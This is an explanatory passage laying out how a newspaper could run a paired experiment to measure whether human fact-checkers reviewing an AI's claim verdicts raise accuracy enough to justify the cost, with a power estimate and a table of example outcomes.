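The AI gives a verdict on every claim. One randomly chosen fact-checker judges the claim without seeing that verdict, and another sees it before making the final decision. Each fact-checker judges 200 claims with the AI's verdict and 200 without it, and never sees the same claim twice. Every claim has a verdict from the AI alone, the human alone and the team, so the comparisons are paired. Before the test, the fact-checkers practise on other claims and learn the right answers. The newspaper also tells them how accurate the AI is on similar claims and how serious an error would be. It records how long each claim takes.

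To compare the scores, the newspaper needs the right answers only for claims with conflicting verdicts. If all three verdicts on a true-or-false claim are the same, they are all right or all wrong, so the claim can't affect the difference between any two scores. Outside experts research the claims with conflicting verdicts, without knowing who gave which verdict. About a third of the newsroom's harder claims would need this research. The experts should also check a random sample of the unanimous claims so the newspaper can estimate the AI's overall accuracy.

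The main result is the team's score minus the AI's, with a paired 95% interval. The newspaper cares about these ten fact-checkers, so it can treat them as fixed. If they override 10% of the AI's verdicts, the interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. The test then has about an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion if the true gain is 0 or 4 points.

| Corrections | Introduced errors | Gain from review | 95% interval | Conclusion |
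|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 5 points | 3.6 to 6.4 | Review pays for itself |
| 130 | 70 | 3 points | 1.6 to 4.4 | Review raises accuracy but may not be worth its cost |
| 100 | 100 | 0 points | −1.4 to 1.4 | Review does not pay for itself |

If the newspaper gets the middle result, it could test more claims or look for a cheaper arrangement. It can already try out routing, because it has verdicts from both the AI and an unaided fact-checker on every claim. It can choose a confidence threshold using half of the claims and test it on the other half.

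When the AI developer releases a new version, the newspaper can update the score for the AI alone by running the new version on the stored claims and having the experts check any new disagreements. Updating the team's score requires a new test with people, because the fact-checkers were responding to the old version's verdicts.
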